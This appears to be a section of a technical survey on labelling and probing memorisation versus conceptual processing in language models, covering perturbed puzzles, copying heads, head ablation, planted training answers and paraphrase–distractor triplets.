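Even with perfect labels, it is not obvious whether exact fact recall counts as conceptual or surface processing. Saynova and colleagues use the term for memory of an abstracted fact, not of an exact string. A model that had memorised only the sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" would probably fail when the template changed to "is originally from". Recall that works across at least five wordings is conceptual in the sense that its result depends on the meaning of the relation, not on one way of expressing it.

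However, the heuristic items pass the same test, since they also need the same answer for five templates. The templates never reword the subject, which contains the name cue. Asking about "the author of *Pippi Longstocking*" would remove the Swedish-sounding name, so a model that still answered "Sweden" could not be relying on it. But a model might also fail because it had not connected the book with its author.

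Other researchers classify recall differently. Hong and colleagues class factual questions as memory rather than reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* lists TriviaQA and Natural Questions as benchmarks with many items that a model can answer by memorisation. However, a model would still answer some of those items correctly if they were thoroughly reworded, so they wouldn't fit the paper's definition of memorisation as near-exact retrieval.

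How to label robust recall depends on what the probe is for. It belongs with conceptual processing if the probe is meant to flag answers that may change when the question is rephrased, but with surface processing if the probe is meant to detect reasoning. Keeping recall as a separate class lets one dataset serve both purposes.

### Solving a puzzle but failing a changed version

Labels for reasoning tasks can come from a similar test. If a model solves a problem but fails a slightly changed version, the researcher labels its original solution as memorised.

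*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which from the characters' statements. A program can replace all or part of one statement so that the puzzle has a different solution but similar difficulty. It can also change only the language, for example by renaming the characters or reordering their statements.

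Their memorisation score for a set of puzzles is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (solved − consistently solved) / total

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 45 of those remain solved, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A low score alone does not indicate reasoning, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

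Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight characters. On the eight-character training puzzles, the score reached about 50% under various changes. Changes to the logic generally produced higher scores than changes to the language. The highest score, about 80% for Llama3-8B, came from reversing the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The researchers suggest models may be biased towards treating knights as honest. A model with that bias could reason correctly about every ordinary puzzle and still be labelled "memorised", so the label's meaning depends partly on which change is used.

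The score for a single solved puzzle is either 0 or 1, so each puzzle gets its own label. Xie and colleagues used these labels to train linear classifiers on three-character puzzles with one part of a statement changed. For Llama3-8B, a classifier using only the text reached an AUROC of 0.627, and one using the best layer's activations reached 0.70. Length was among the useful text features. GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public, but a text classifier reached 0.629 when the model had been trained on answers alone and 0.787 when it had been trained on worked solutions.

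The advantage of activations over text is small. The test set had at most 200 puzzles, so the standard error of each score is at least about 0.04, and picking the best of many layers tends to inflate the result.

These labels also may not describe memorisation. On three-character puzzles, the fine-tuned models were about as consistent on training puzzles as on unseen test puzzles. If a model fails changed versions of unseen puzzles as often as changed versions of training puzzles, many of the failures probably reflect general unreliability.

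Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle of a certain kind with probability 0.8. It will fail the changed version of 20% of the puzzles it solved, and all of these will be labelled "memorised". If the label instead requires failing at least three of five changed versions, the share falls to about 6%, assuming independent failures. Applying the same procedure to unseen puzzles would give the null, the share labelled "memorised" when memorisation is impossible.

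It also helps to record which wrong answer the model gives. Repeating the old solution is much better evidence of recall than giving a new wrong answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* treats this repetition as the sign of recall, but Xie and colleagues' score does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides some support for the general approach. It tested nine recent models on familiar riddles and near-copies with the trick removed. The more a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the near-copy (0.76), as expected if memory of the original interferes. But models treated 49.7% of the near-copies as if they contained a trick, and the study suggests that the riddle format alone may cause this.

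A model can also fail a changed problem because it has memorised a technique rather than an answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) modified 279 difficult competition problems, and all models did worse on versions that needed a different approach. Many errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking whether it still fitted. Applying a technique that works across many wordings and numbers is hardly surface processing in the usual sense, even though the model fails the changed problem.

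*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) varies how much the text is changed instead of using a single edit. It proposes that performance on memorised text collapses after minor corruption, such as flipping 2% of the bits, while performance on other text declines gradually. Its example compares GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text, but these texts differ in style as well as familiarity.

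Labels can also come from whether a model completes a text exactly. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave models part of a mathematics problem and labelled the problem contaminated, meaning it had probably leaked into the training data, if they completed the text exactly. The contaminated problems came from two benchmarks and the clean ones from three others. A classifier that tracked how digit probabilities changed across the layers reached AUROCs between 0.905 and 0.982 on the original wording.

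Since the two classes came from different benchmarks, the classifier may have learned to recognise the benchmark. He et al. then fine-tuned a model on a set of target problems and applied the unchanged classifier. Before fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 2.2% of the problems, although the model could reproduce 17.8% exactly and the labelling rule would call all of those contaminated. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 45.1%, and the model could reproduce 78.5%. Training on the problems clearly affected the classifier's output. Fine-tuning may leave different traces from the original training, but a classifier that mainly detected exact memorisation should have flagged more of the problems.

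### What label errors do to the score

All these procedures assign some wrong labels, and random errors lower a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose a probe has true accuracy a, and each test label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the item or the probe's prediction. The probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.20, this is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. A probe that looks mediocre may therefore be very good. Even a perfect probe would score only 1 − e, or 0.80. If e is known, solving for a recovers the true accuracy:

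a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Random errors in the training labels weaken the signal a probe learns from, but more examples can make up for this. If the two classes are balanced and a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the average activation of each labelled class is a mixture of (1 − e) times its own true average and e times the other's. The difference between the averages is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, or 0.6 when e = 0.20, but its direction stays the same.

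This no longer holds when errors depend on the input, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls instance-dependent noise. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, but all 100 match whether the name is famous. A probe that detects fame will score 100% on test items labelled the same way, though its true accuracy is 80%. A probe that perfectly detects the type of processing will score only 80%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the wrong probe.

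A probe that scores clearly above 1 − e has learned some of the label errors. For example, if e = 0.20 and the measured accuracy is 1.00, the correction formula gives a true accuracy of 0.80/0.60 = 1.33, which is impossible.

Estimating e is harder. A researcher can label the items twice, using different paraphrases or changed versions each time. If the errors in each round are independent and occur at rate e, the two sets of labels will differ on 2e(1 − e) of the items, or 32% when e = 0.20. But errors that both rounds share, such as those caused by a familiar name, will not show up as differences.

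PRISM's filters make systematic errors. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where the filters found no cue, compared with 8,352 where they found exactly one type of cue. The model cannot have known these answers, so the filters must have missed something. More than half of the misses, 938, involved the "capital of" relation, for which the name filter is not available. Saynova and colleagues excluded these cases from the heuristic class, but they used the same filters to select real subjects for the recall class. The page-view threshold removes some of the mistakes there. The rest are likely to be concentrated in the same relation, so a probe could learn to associate "capital of" with recall.

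## Labels fixed by the task or by the model's training

When a task can be done with only one kind of processing, a correct answer determines the label. A model cannot translate "dog" into French by copying its letters, so a correct translation is labeled conceptual. Correctly reproducing a string of random tokens is labeled surface, since understanding cannot produce the string. Training can also determine the label. If researchers teach a model that 3536 + 4028 = 6108, a later answer of 6108 must come from memory, because addition gives 7564.

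Labels fixed by the task or by the model's training don't depend on a judge's opinion or on how a model happens to respond to a reworded question, but they exist only for rather unusual tasks and models.

### Two ways to copy a word

The copying routes that Feucht and colleagues found consist of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it reads as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head attends to "window", the token the model will write next, and copies it. A concept induction head attends to "ane", the last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word, and copies the word as a unit.

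To find the heads of each type, the researchers built prompts from random tokens x₁…xₙ followed by a name c₁…c_m that spans several tokens. After a line break, the same sequence began again and stopped after c₁. A corrupted version had different tokens before the line break, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the last repeated random token, x′ₙ, and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted run. A head's concept score is the average rise in the probability of the name's second token:

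ConceptCopying(l, h) = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, with head h's output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt) ]

Here l is the layer and C is a set of 1,024 names. The token score replaces the names with random strings r from a set R and looks at the first token instead:

TokenCopying(l, h) = (1/|R|) Σ_r [ P(r₁ | corrupted prompt, with head h's output inserted) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt) ]

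Using c₂ rules out heads that carry only the next token, because the model predicts c₂ one position after the insertion. A head that raises c₂'s probability could still be copying arbitrary lists of tokens, but the largest effects on the second token of random strings were at least three times smaller. All these effects are tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011 on average, so the researchers removed heads in groups.

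They tested the groups on lists of ten words followed by a second list for the model to complete. The second list could repeat the words, translate them into English or give their synonyms or antonyms. Pairs that began with the same token were excluded, since a model could translate those by copying. To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on ordinary text, a procedure known as mean ablation. Llama-2-7b gave the cleanest results:

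| Task | Possible by copying tokens | Possible by meaning | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | yes | no | fails | unaffected |
| Translate, give synonyms or antonyms | no | yes | unaffected | accuracy falls |
| Copy English words | yes | yes | unaffected | unaffected |

Another experiment supports the claim that the concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the heads' outputs while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese translation of the first word.

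The split was less clean elsewhere. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also damaged the copying of random tokens, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the model's token and concept routes may be partly fused because it was trained on far less text. In Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words, where copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word.

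With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These are a few chosen examples, and Pythia's version of the sentence changed its meaning. But the Llama models lost the wording while keeping most of the content, and their outputs are some of the most direct illustrations available of the distinction between conceptual and surface processing.

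### Labelling a single item by removing heads

Feucht and colleagues trained no probe to tell the two kinds of processing apart, and they measured accuracy over whole tasks. But their heads suggest a way to label individual items. Take an item that the model answers correctly, remove each group of heads in turn, and see whether the answer survives:

| Without token heads | Without concept heads | Label |
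|---|---|---|
| answer breaks | answer survives | surface |
| answer survives | answer breaks | conceptual |
| answer survives | answer survives | none: either route is enough |
| answer breaks | answer breaks | none: both are necessary, or the damage is general |

Probabilities give a finer measure than right or wrong. For the token heads, the drop is

D_token = ln P(answer) − ln P(answer | token heads removed)

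and D_concept has the same form. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.05 without the token heads and 0.85 without the concept heads, the drops are 2.89 and 0.06. Whether 2.89 is large depends on how much the model suffers from losing any heads at all, so the comparison should include equally large groups of random heads from similar layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used such a control. Removing all induction heads reduced two small models to chance at predicting token sequences, while removing as many randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

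The probe should then be trained on activations from the intact model, because a probe trained on activations recorded during the removals could learn to detect the damage instead of the route.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) set a precedent for labelling by removal and then training a probe, although they studied steps in written mathematical solutions. They deleted steps and checked whether the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts. They labelled steps important or removable and left an ambiguous group unlabelled. Probes on the activations reached at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for a language-model judge that read the same text. Classifiers based on the step's words fell in between.

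Leaving out the ambiguous steps keeps the labels clean but makes the test easier, so the 80% figure applies only to clear cases. The probes also worked well when the activations came from one model and the labels from another. That suggests importance is largely a property of the written solution, which different models detect in similar ways. A label for the kind of processing a particular model uses shouldn't transfer so easily.

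### When an answer survives the removal

If a model gives the same answer after some attention heads are removed, it may still have been using them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and three heads help it produce "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

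A model may therefore rely on token heads to copy an item and still copy it after those heads are removed. Most such items would get no label, which wastes data but does no other harm. A more serious error occurs when an item needs both routes and only the token heads have backups. Copying would then fail only when the concept heads are removed, and the item would be mislabeled as conceptual.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much each head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. Their method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. A researcher could use this method to find the token heads' backups and remove them too. On English text, though, the concept heads also act as a backup for the token heads, so the search would fail to separate the two routes.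 The researcher would have to run it on random tokens, where meaning doesn't help.

The method used to remove a component also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places different methods on one scale, λ, using a task in which models judge statements true or false. At λ = 1 a component keeps its normal signal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the true version of a statement from the false one, and at −1 its signal is reversed. Setting a component to zero or to its average gives a different λ for different prompts. The same procedure may therefore remove more of the signal from one item than from another, and the labels would partly reflect that difference.

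Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the idea that backups switch on after a removal. They fitted a line to the contribution E of each downstream component r:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so their support for the right verdict rose steadily as the signal weakened. On this account, the opposition existed before removal, and removal releases it. Under either account, labels have the same problem, because the measured drop understates the removed heads' contribution. Most of the evidence here comes from single neurons in a true-or-false task, so copying heads may behave differently. An easy precaution is to keep only labels that hold under two methods of removal.

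### Random tokens differ from words in more than the route

A researcher could skip the removals and use the tasks themselves as labels, with random-token copying as surface and translation as conceptual. The labels would then be about as certain as they can be, but the two classes would differ in almost every other way too. The translation prompts contain real words, a second language and different headings, while the random-token prompts are mostly fragments and far harder to predict. The answer already appears in the prompt in the copying task, but usually doesn't in translation. A text-only baseline would almost certainly separate the classes, which is the same problem as using one benchmark per label.

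Replacing a few familiar words with nonsense tokens would narrow the difference between the texts, though a model may react to the strangeness of the tokens themselves. Using only English copying would remove the difference almost entirely, since every item would then have the same format and kind of vocabulary. But labels are easiest to obtain where the texts differ most, and English copying items survive both removals, so hardly any of them would get a label.

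One compromise is to remove more and more heads until the model fails on the English items, and to record which route's removal causes failure first on each item. This would probably yield some labels of each kind. However, removing token heads might well cause failure first on rare words, so word frequency could predict the label and would need to be matched between the two kinds.

Another option is to force the route by running the same English text with and without the token heads, and labeling the activations from the run without them conceptual. The text is then identical in both classes, but replacing a head's varying output with a fixed average shifts the residual stream in a consistent direction, which a linear probe will easily find.

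Looking for word meaning in the activation would not help either, because a word's meaning and spelling are both present whichever one the model goes on to use. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of the 80 strongest concept heads to extract the part of an activation that those heads would copy. With this part alone, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw activations. The token heads' weights, applied to the same activations, worked better for spelling sums such as coding − code + dance.

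### Training that discourages copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to produce a model that never learned to copy token by token, so that its correct answers would have to come from some other process. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and left out of the training loss any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

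After 5,000 steps, the new model repeated random tokens with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Accuracy fell much less on tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. At the end of training, the new model averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the prompt's worked examples never contained the answer, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

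This is good evidence that the abilities can be separated, but it doesn't yield labels directly. By the end of training, the model still had about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random tokens. It also became worse at repeating natural text, which its concept heads could have helped with, so the training seems to have discouraged repetition by any mechanism. And a probe trained to distinguish this model's activations from an ordinary model's could succeed by detecting differences in their weights that are unrelated to copying.

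### Planting wrong answers

Deliberately wrong training labels avoid the comparison between models, because one model holds both the rule and the exceptions. In the addition task of Du and colleagues, the training set had 40,000 sums, 2,000 of them with a planted wrong answer. The researchers scored the model in three ways:

| Split | Items | Answer counted as right | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
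| Noisy | the corrupted training sums | the planted answer | the model has memorised it |
| Corrected | the same sums | the true answer, which training never showed | the model applies the rule |
| Validation | 10,000 unseen sums | the true answer | the model applies the rule |

By the end of training, the noisy and validation scores were both nearly perfect, so the researcher knows where the output comes from in each case. If the items to corrupt are chosen at random, the label also can't be predicted from the text. For example, nothing about 3536 + 4028 marks it as one of the exceptions. No method based on benchmarks, judges or behaviour has this advantage.

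The planted answers must be wrong. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a random new label can match the old one. With ten possible labels, randomly relabelling 20% of a dataset mislabels only about 18% of it. Du and colleagues ruled this out by making every digit wrong.

They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer and checks which token comes out. With it, they found correct first digits halfway through the network, where the planted digit came out on only about 10% of the memorised sums. A much larger network, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 design trained from scratch on the same task, also computed the correct answer before replacing it with the planted one.

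The choice of the logit lens matters here because a trained probe can learn that when the numbers being added start with 1 and 7, the total usually begins with 8. Du and colleagues estimate that such a probe could reach 50% accuracy from the leading digits alone, so it might appear to find a correct answer that the model never computed. Their two-step questions about people don't allow this shortcut. On those questions, a linear probe recovered the correct person for more than 30% of the memorised items, compared with 5% for guessing.

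Memorisation also relies partly on the general computation. The connections that mattered for unseen items were often a subset of those that mattered for memorised ones. The researchers took MLP activations from a checkpoint saved before the model had memorised anything and put them into the finished model. Recall of the planted answers dropped sharply, but accuracy on unseen sums hardly fell. The model seems to have memorised answers through small adjustments to neurons it already used for addition. For example, one neuron's activation on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

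Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much noisier labels. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks' raw output was badly corrupted, but they solved unseen sums almost perfectly when only the strongest periodic pattern in each neuron's weights was kept. Selecting whole neurons worked much less well, so the rule and the exceptions shared neurons.

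The two studies found different timing. Du and colleagues' model learned the rule first and the exceptions later, whereas Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones from the start. Liu and Lu attribute this to training on the whole dataset at every step. An early checkpoint may therefore already have memorised some wrong answers, so anyone who wants to use one as a model "before memorisation" should first check its answers on the corrupted items.

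### What to call a memorised answer

If the model still performs ordinary addition on a sum it has memorised, the label "surface" is correct for the output but at least partly wrong for the middle layers. A probe trained on those layers would learn to classify activations as "surface" even when they contain the correct sum.

Using two separate yes-or-no labels, the option raised earlier, avoids this problem. The first label records whether the output came from memory, which is known from which sums were planted in training. The second records whether the correct result appears at the layer in question, which the logit lens can estimate. Unseen sums would be "no" on the first label and "yes" on the second. Memorised sums would all be "yes" on the first, but some would be "yes" and others "no" on the second. A "no" on the second label is less reliable, because the model may represent the result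 in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

The label also depends on the token position. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a memorised sum, the model completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly. Whether the model recalls the answer is determined at the equals sign, so an activation from a later digit needs a separate check before it gets the same label.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on labels from planted answers. They taught GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 to add four numbers but to output a random code whenever the last two formed one of ten special pairs. They stopped training while the models still sometimes output the code and sometimes the true sum. They looked for prompts where swapping the first two numbers changed which of these the model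 produced, and labelled the version that gave the code memorisation and the version that gave the sum generalisation. A second task used statements about people and colours, with reordered sentences instead of swapped numbers.

The pairs have nearly identical wording, and the classifiers became more accurate in deeper layers. But in each arithmetic pair, the model is about to produce a code for one version and a number for the other, so a classifier on late layers may only be detecting the upcoming output. The labels also fit awkwardly with the definition used here, because a model whose answer depends on the order of two numbers in a sum is sensitive to surface form in both versions, including the one where it happens to add correctly.

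Shifting the neurons identified in the arithmetic task turned memorised answers into inferred ones in 65.9% of cases on the colour task, but transfer from the colour task to the arithmetic task succeeded in only 15.4%. Random shifts always produced answers that were neither memorised nor inferred. They evidently broke the model, so they are a poor baseline.

### Whether ordinary models behave this way

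Feucht and colleagues worked with ordinary pretrained models, so the realism of their labels is not in doubt. But their method can't label most questions people ask a model, because copying heads can label an item only if the answer involves carrying words over from the context.

Planted answers can in principle cover any task with a rule, but the models are less like ordinary language models. Du and colleagues' tiny addition model was trained on the same data about 600 times. Its vocabulary contained only digits, a plus sign and an equals sign, so no one could reword a question to test whether the result depends on meaning. The larger Qwen network was also trained only on sums. Huang and colleagues' Llama model is the closest to an ordinary one because they added the exceptions by fine-tuning a pretrained network.

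Planted answers contradict the rule, whereas most of what an ordinary model memorises is true, and this difference may matter more than size. Every memorised item in these datasets has a wrong output, and the network often has two conflicting candidate answers for it. A probe could learn to detect the error or the conflict, and would then miss a model that recalls a correct solution.

Training a model on correct answers that it cannot work out would separate recall from error. A researcher could fine-tune the model on the products of randomly chosen large numbers and confirm that it almost always fails on products it has not seen. Its correct answers on the trained products would then have to come from memory. If a probe trained on planted errors failed to recognise these answers as recalled, it would be tracking error rather than recall.

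## Paraphrase pairs and control of lexical overlap

Copying heads and planted answers cannot be used to label most ordinary questions. Labelling those by the model's behaviour requires paraphrases, which keep a question's meaning but change its words, and distractors, which keep most of the words but change the meaning so that the correct answer also changes.

### Why one kind of pair is not enough

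Suppose a model is given one sentence and has to identify who has the bicycle afterwards. The table gives three versions of the sentence and the answers of two models with no information about lending.

| Version | Sentence | Correct answer | Model that always says "Ben" | Model that picks the last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Ana lent a bicycle to Ben. | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Paraphrase | Ben borrowed a bike from Ana. | Ben | Ben | Ana |
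| Distractor | Ben lent a bicycle to Ana. | Ana | Ben | Ana |

Both models get the anchor right. The one that always says "Ben" fails only on the distractor, and the one that picks the last name fails only on the paraphrase.

A model could still get the full triplet right by picking the name after "to", or the first name if there is no "to". This rule would fail on a second paraphrase, "Ana let Ben borrow a bike", because it would pick Ana. Each item therefore needs several paraphrases and several distractors.

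### Where high-overlap pairs came from

Researchers first built distractors of this kind to test models that compare two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, a second sentence made only of words from the first usually followed from it, so a model could use word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 such examples and the wrong answer for 261. The researchers wrote new examples where it fails, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on these examples, where guessing would give 50%.

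They also chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible. If a swap produces "The book read the student", a model can reject it without comparing the two sentences. Distractors for a process label also need to be plausible, because otherwise a probe could learn to detect implausible text.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made the 108,463 high-overlap pairs in *PAWS* by swapping words within a sentence or translating it into German and back. On Wikipedia sentences, 88% of the swaps changed the meaning, while 95% of the back translations kept it. A classifier could therefore have guessed the label by recognising the method. To counter this, the researchers also paired swapped sentences with back translations of the same source, so that back-translated text appeared under both labels.

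BERT, then a leading language model, scored 33% on PAWS pairs after training on ordinary question pairs, and 85% once training included about 12,000 PAWS pairs. *ParaFusion* (2024) later judged the human-labelled part of PAWS to be high quality but much of the rest to be noisy. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) took the opposite approach to PAWS and collected paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

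### What triplets show about activations

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor to test whether a model's activations group texts by meaning or by wording. One set of triplets came from CounterFact. A typical anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". For each item, the researchers ranked ten candidate distractors by word-sequence overlap with the anchor and kept the top five. The set had 125,000 triplets, 25 for each of 5,000 items.

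The other set was SugarCrepe++, which Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) built from image captions and described in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*. For example, the caption "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and a distractor that replaces the caption's "inside" with "outside". Rizwan and colleagues used only the text.

At each layer ℓ, they scaled every activation to length 1 and counted the triplets in which the anchor a and paraphrase p were closer to each other than either was to the distractor d:

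SR_ℓ = (1/N) Σ 1[ dist_ℓ(a, p) < min( dist_ℓ(a, d), dist_ℓ(p, d) ) ]

N is the number of triplets, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos. If the anchor has a cosine of 0.80 with its paraphrase and 0.95 with its distractor, the distances are 0.63 and 0.32, so the triplet fails. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third. A lower rate means that shared words bring the distractor closer.

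The tests covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, before and after instruction tuning, and two models trained specifically to represent the meaning of texts. In the ordinary models, wording skewed the distances at every depth, though less in the later layers. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, success often dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered. When they used only the last token, success stayed flat or rose slowly until the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and helped more in the second.

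The two specialised models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or thing. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changed. A triplet set whose distractors only change names would therefore miss many failures.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token the model had read at a given position. The probes performed best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Scores on several tests of meaning, including text classification and retrieval, also dipped at around 40% to 60% of the model's depth, although scores on clustering and reranking did not. Some of these tests trained a linear classifier on the activations, so the limitations of distance measures don't fully explain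 the dip.

Later layers are a better place to start with a process probe than middle layers. Individual words are harder to read in the middle layers (roughly 13 to 19 in a 32-layer model), which could help a process probe, but meaning is also harder to read there, and shared words distorted the distances most at about the same depth. The best starting point is not necessarily the last layer, since scores on the tests of meaning usually peaked just before or at the end. These tests measure what an activation reveals about a text, not how the model reached its answer, so it is still worth training a process probe at every layer and choosing one on validation data.

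*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that, at every layer, a shared word form made activations more similar than a shared meaning did.

Averaging over tokens separated paraphrases from distractors better than using the last token did on CounterFact, but the advantage was usually smaller on SugarCrepe++. The last word may explain part of this difference. In CounterFact's Justin Fleming example, the anchor and distractor both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to". In SugarCrepe++'s motorcycle example, all three captions end in a full stop. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also found paraphrases more similar when it averaged the representations of their last three tokens than when it concatenated them, which preserves token order.

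The last token suits a process probe anyway, because the model produces its answer there, whereas an average also includes tokens that the model read before reaching the question. The simplest remedy is to end every version with the same words, such as the same question followed by "Answer:", so that the last token is always the same.

### From pairs to process labels

The labels have to come from how the model answers the paraphrases and distractors. If a researcher instead labels every paraphrase conceptual and every distractor surface, the probe will learn to tell two kinds of text apart.

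Suppose each anchor that the model answers correctly has five paraphrases and five distractors. One reasonable rule is to label the item conceptual if the model gets at least four of each right. The item counts as surface if the model repeats the anchor's answer on at least four distractors, or fails at least four paraphrases while getting the distractors right. All other items stay unlabelled.

This rule tolerates some unreliability. A model that always works from meaning but makes a random mistake on 20% of versions gets at least four out of five right with probability

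0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.74

It would therefore meet the conceptual standard on both sets for about 54% of items (0.74²). It would make four or more mistakes on a given set less than 1% of the time, so hardly any items would get the surface label by accident, but nearly half would get no label.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested models on school mathematics problems that had been paraphrased or had one number changed. In English, without written reasoning, R1-Qwen-32B solved 81% of the paraphrased problems and gave the original answer to 32% of those with a changed number. With written reasoning, the figures were 99% and 20%. A check with another model found that around 10% of the problems with a changed number still had their original answer, so repeating it was sometimes correct. The study also selected problems that the model had solved at least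 once in ten attempts, and the model would probably fail some of those again even if the wording stayed the same.

The researcher should therefore rerun the original wording as well. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models the same questions repeatedly and in different wordings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different, so more than a third of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred without rewording. Disagreement was higher between different wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

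The label is attached to the anchor's activation and describes how the model reached its output. Du and colleagues showed with planted sums that earlier layers may still contain the result of a different process. If the other versions of an item also enter the training data, all versions of that item have to stay on the same side of the split.

### Measuring and matching overlap

Measures of overlap differ in what they count. Faghih and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and discarded paraphrases that scored above 0.8. Edit distance counts the words that have to change to turn one text into the other. Shared word pairs are more sensitive to local order. The bicycle sentences give:

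| Measure | Anchor and paraphrase | Anchor and distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words ÷ shorter length | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Words to replace | 5 | 2 |
| Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

By the first measure, the distractor is identical to the anchor. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an inversion rate, which is the fraction of pairs of shared words that have changed order. For the bicycle anchor and distractor, it is 9 out of 15, or 0.6. For a probe, it makes sense to count the model's tokens too, because two different words can share a token.

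Lexical overlap between a text and its paraphrases can bias the labels, even when the probe's input is only the activation from that one text. A question full of names and numbers leaves little to reword, so its paraphrases keep most of the original words and the model passes the paraphrase test more easily. Such questions would then get the conceptual label more often, and the probe could learn to detect names and numbers instead of conceptual processing.

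*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested whether models could draw inferences from metaphorical sentences. Accuracy depended more on lexical overlap and sentence length than on whether a sentence contained a metaphor. Most of its datasets came from replacing one expression with another, which keeps overlap high.

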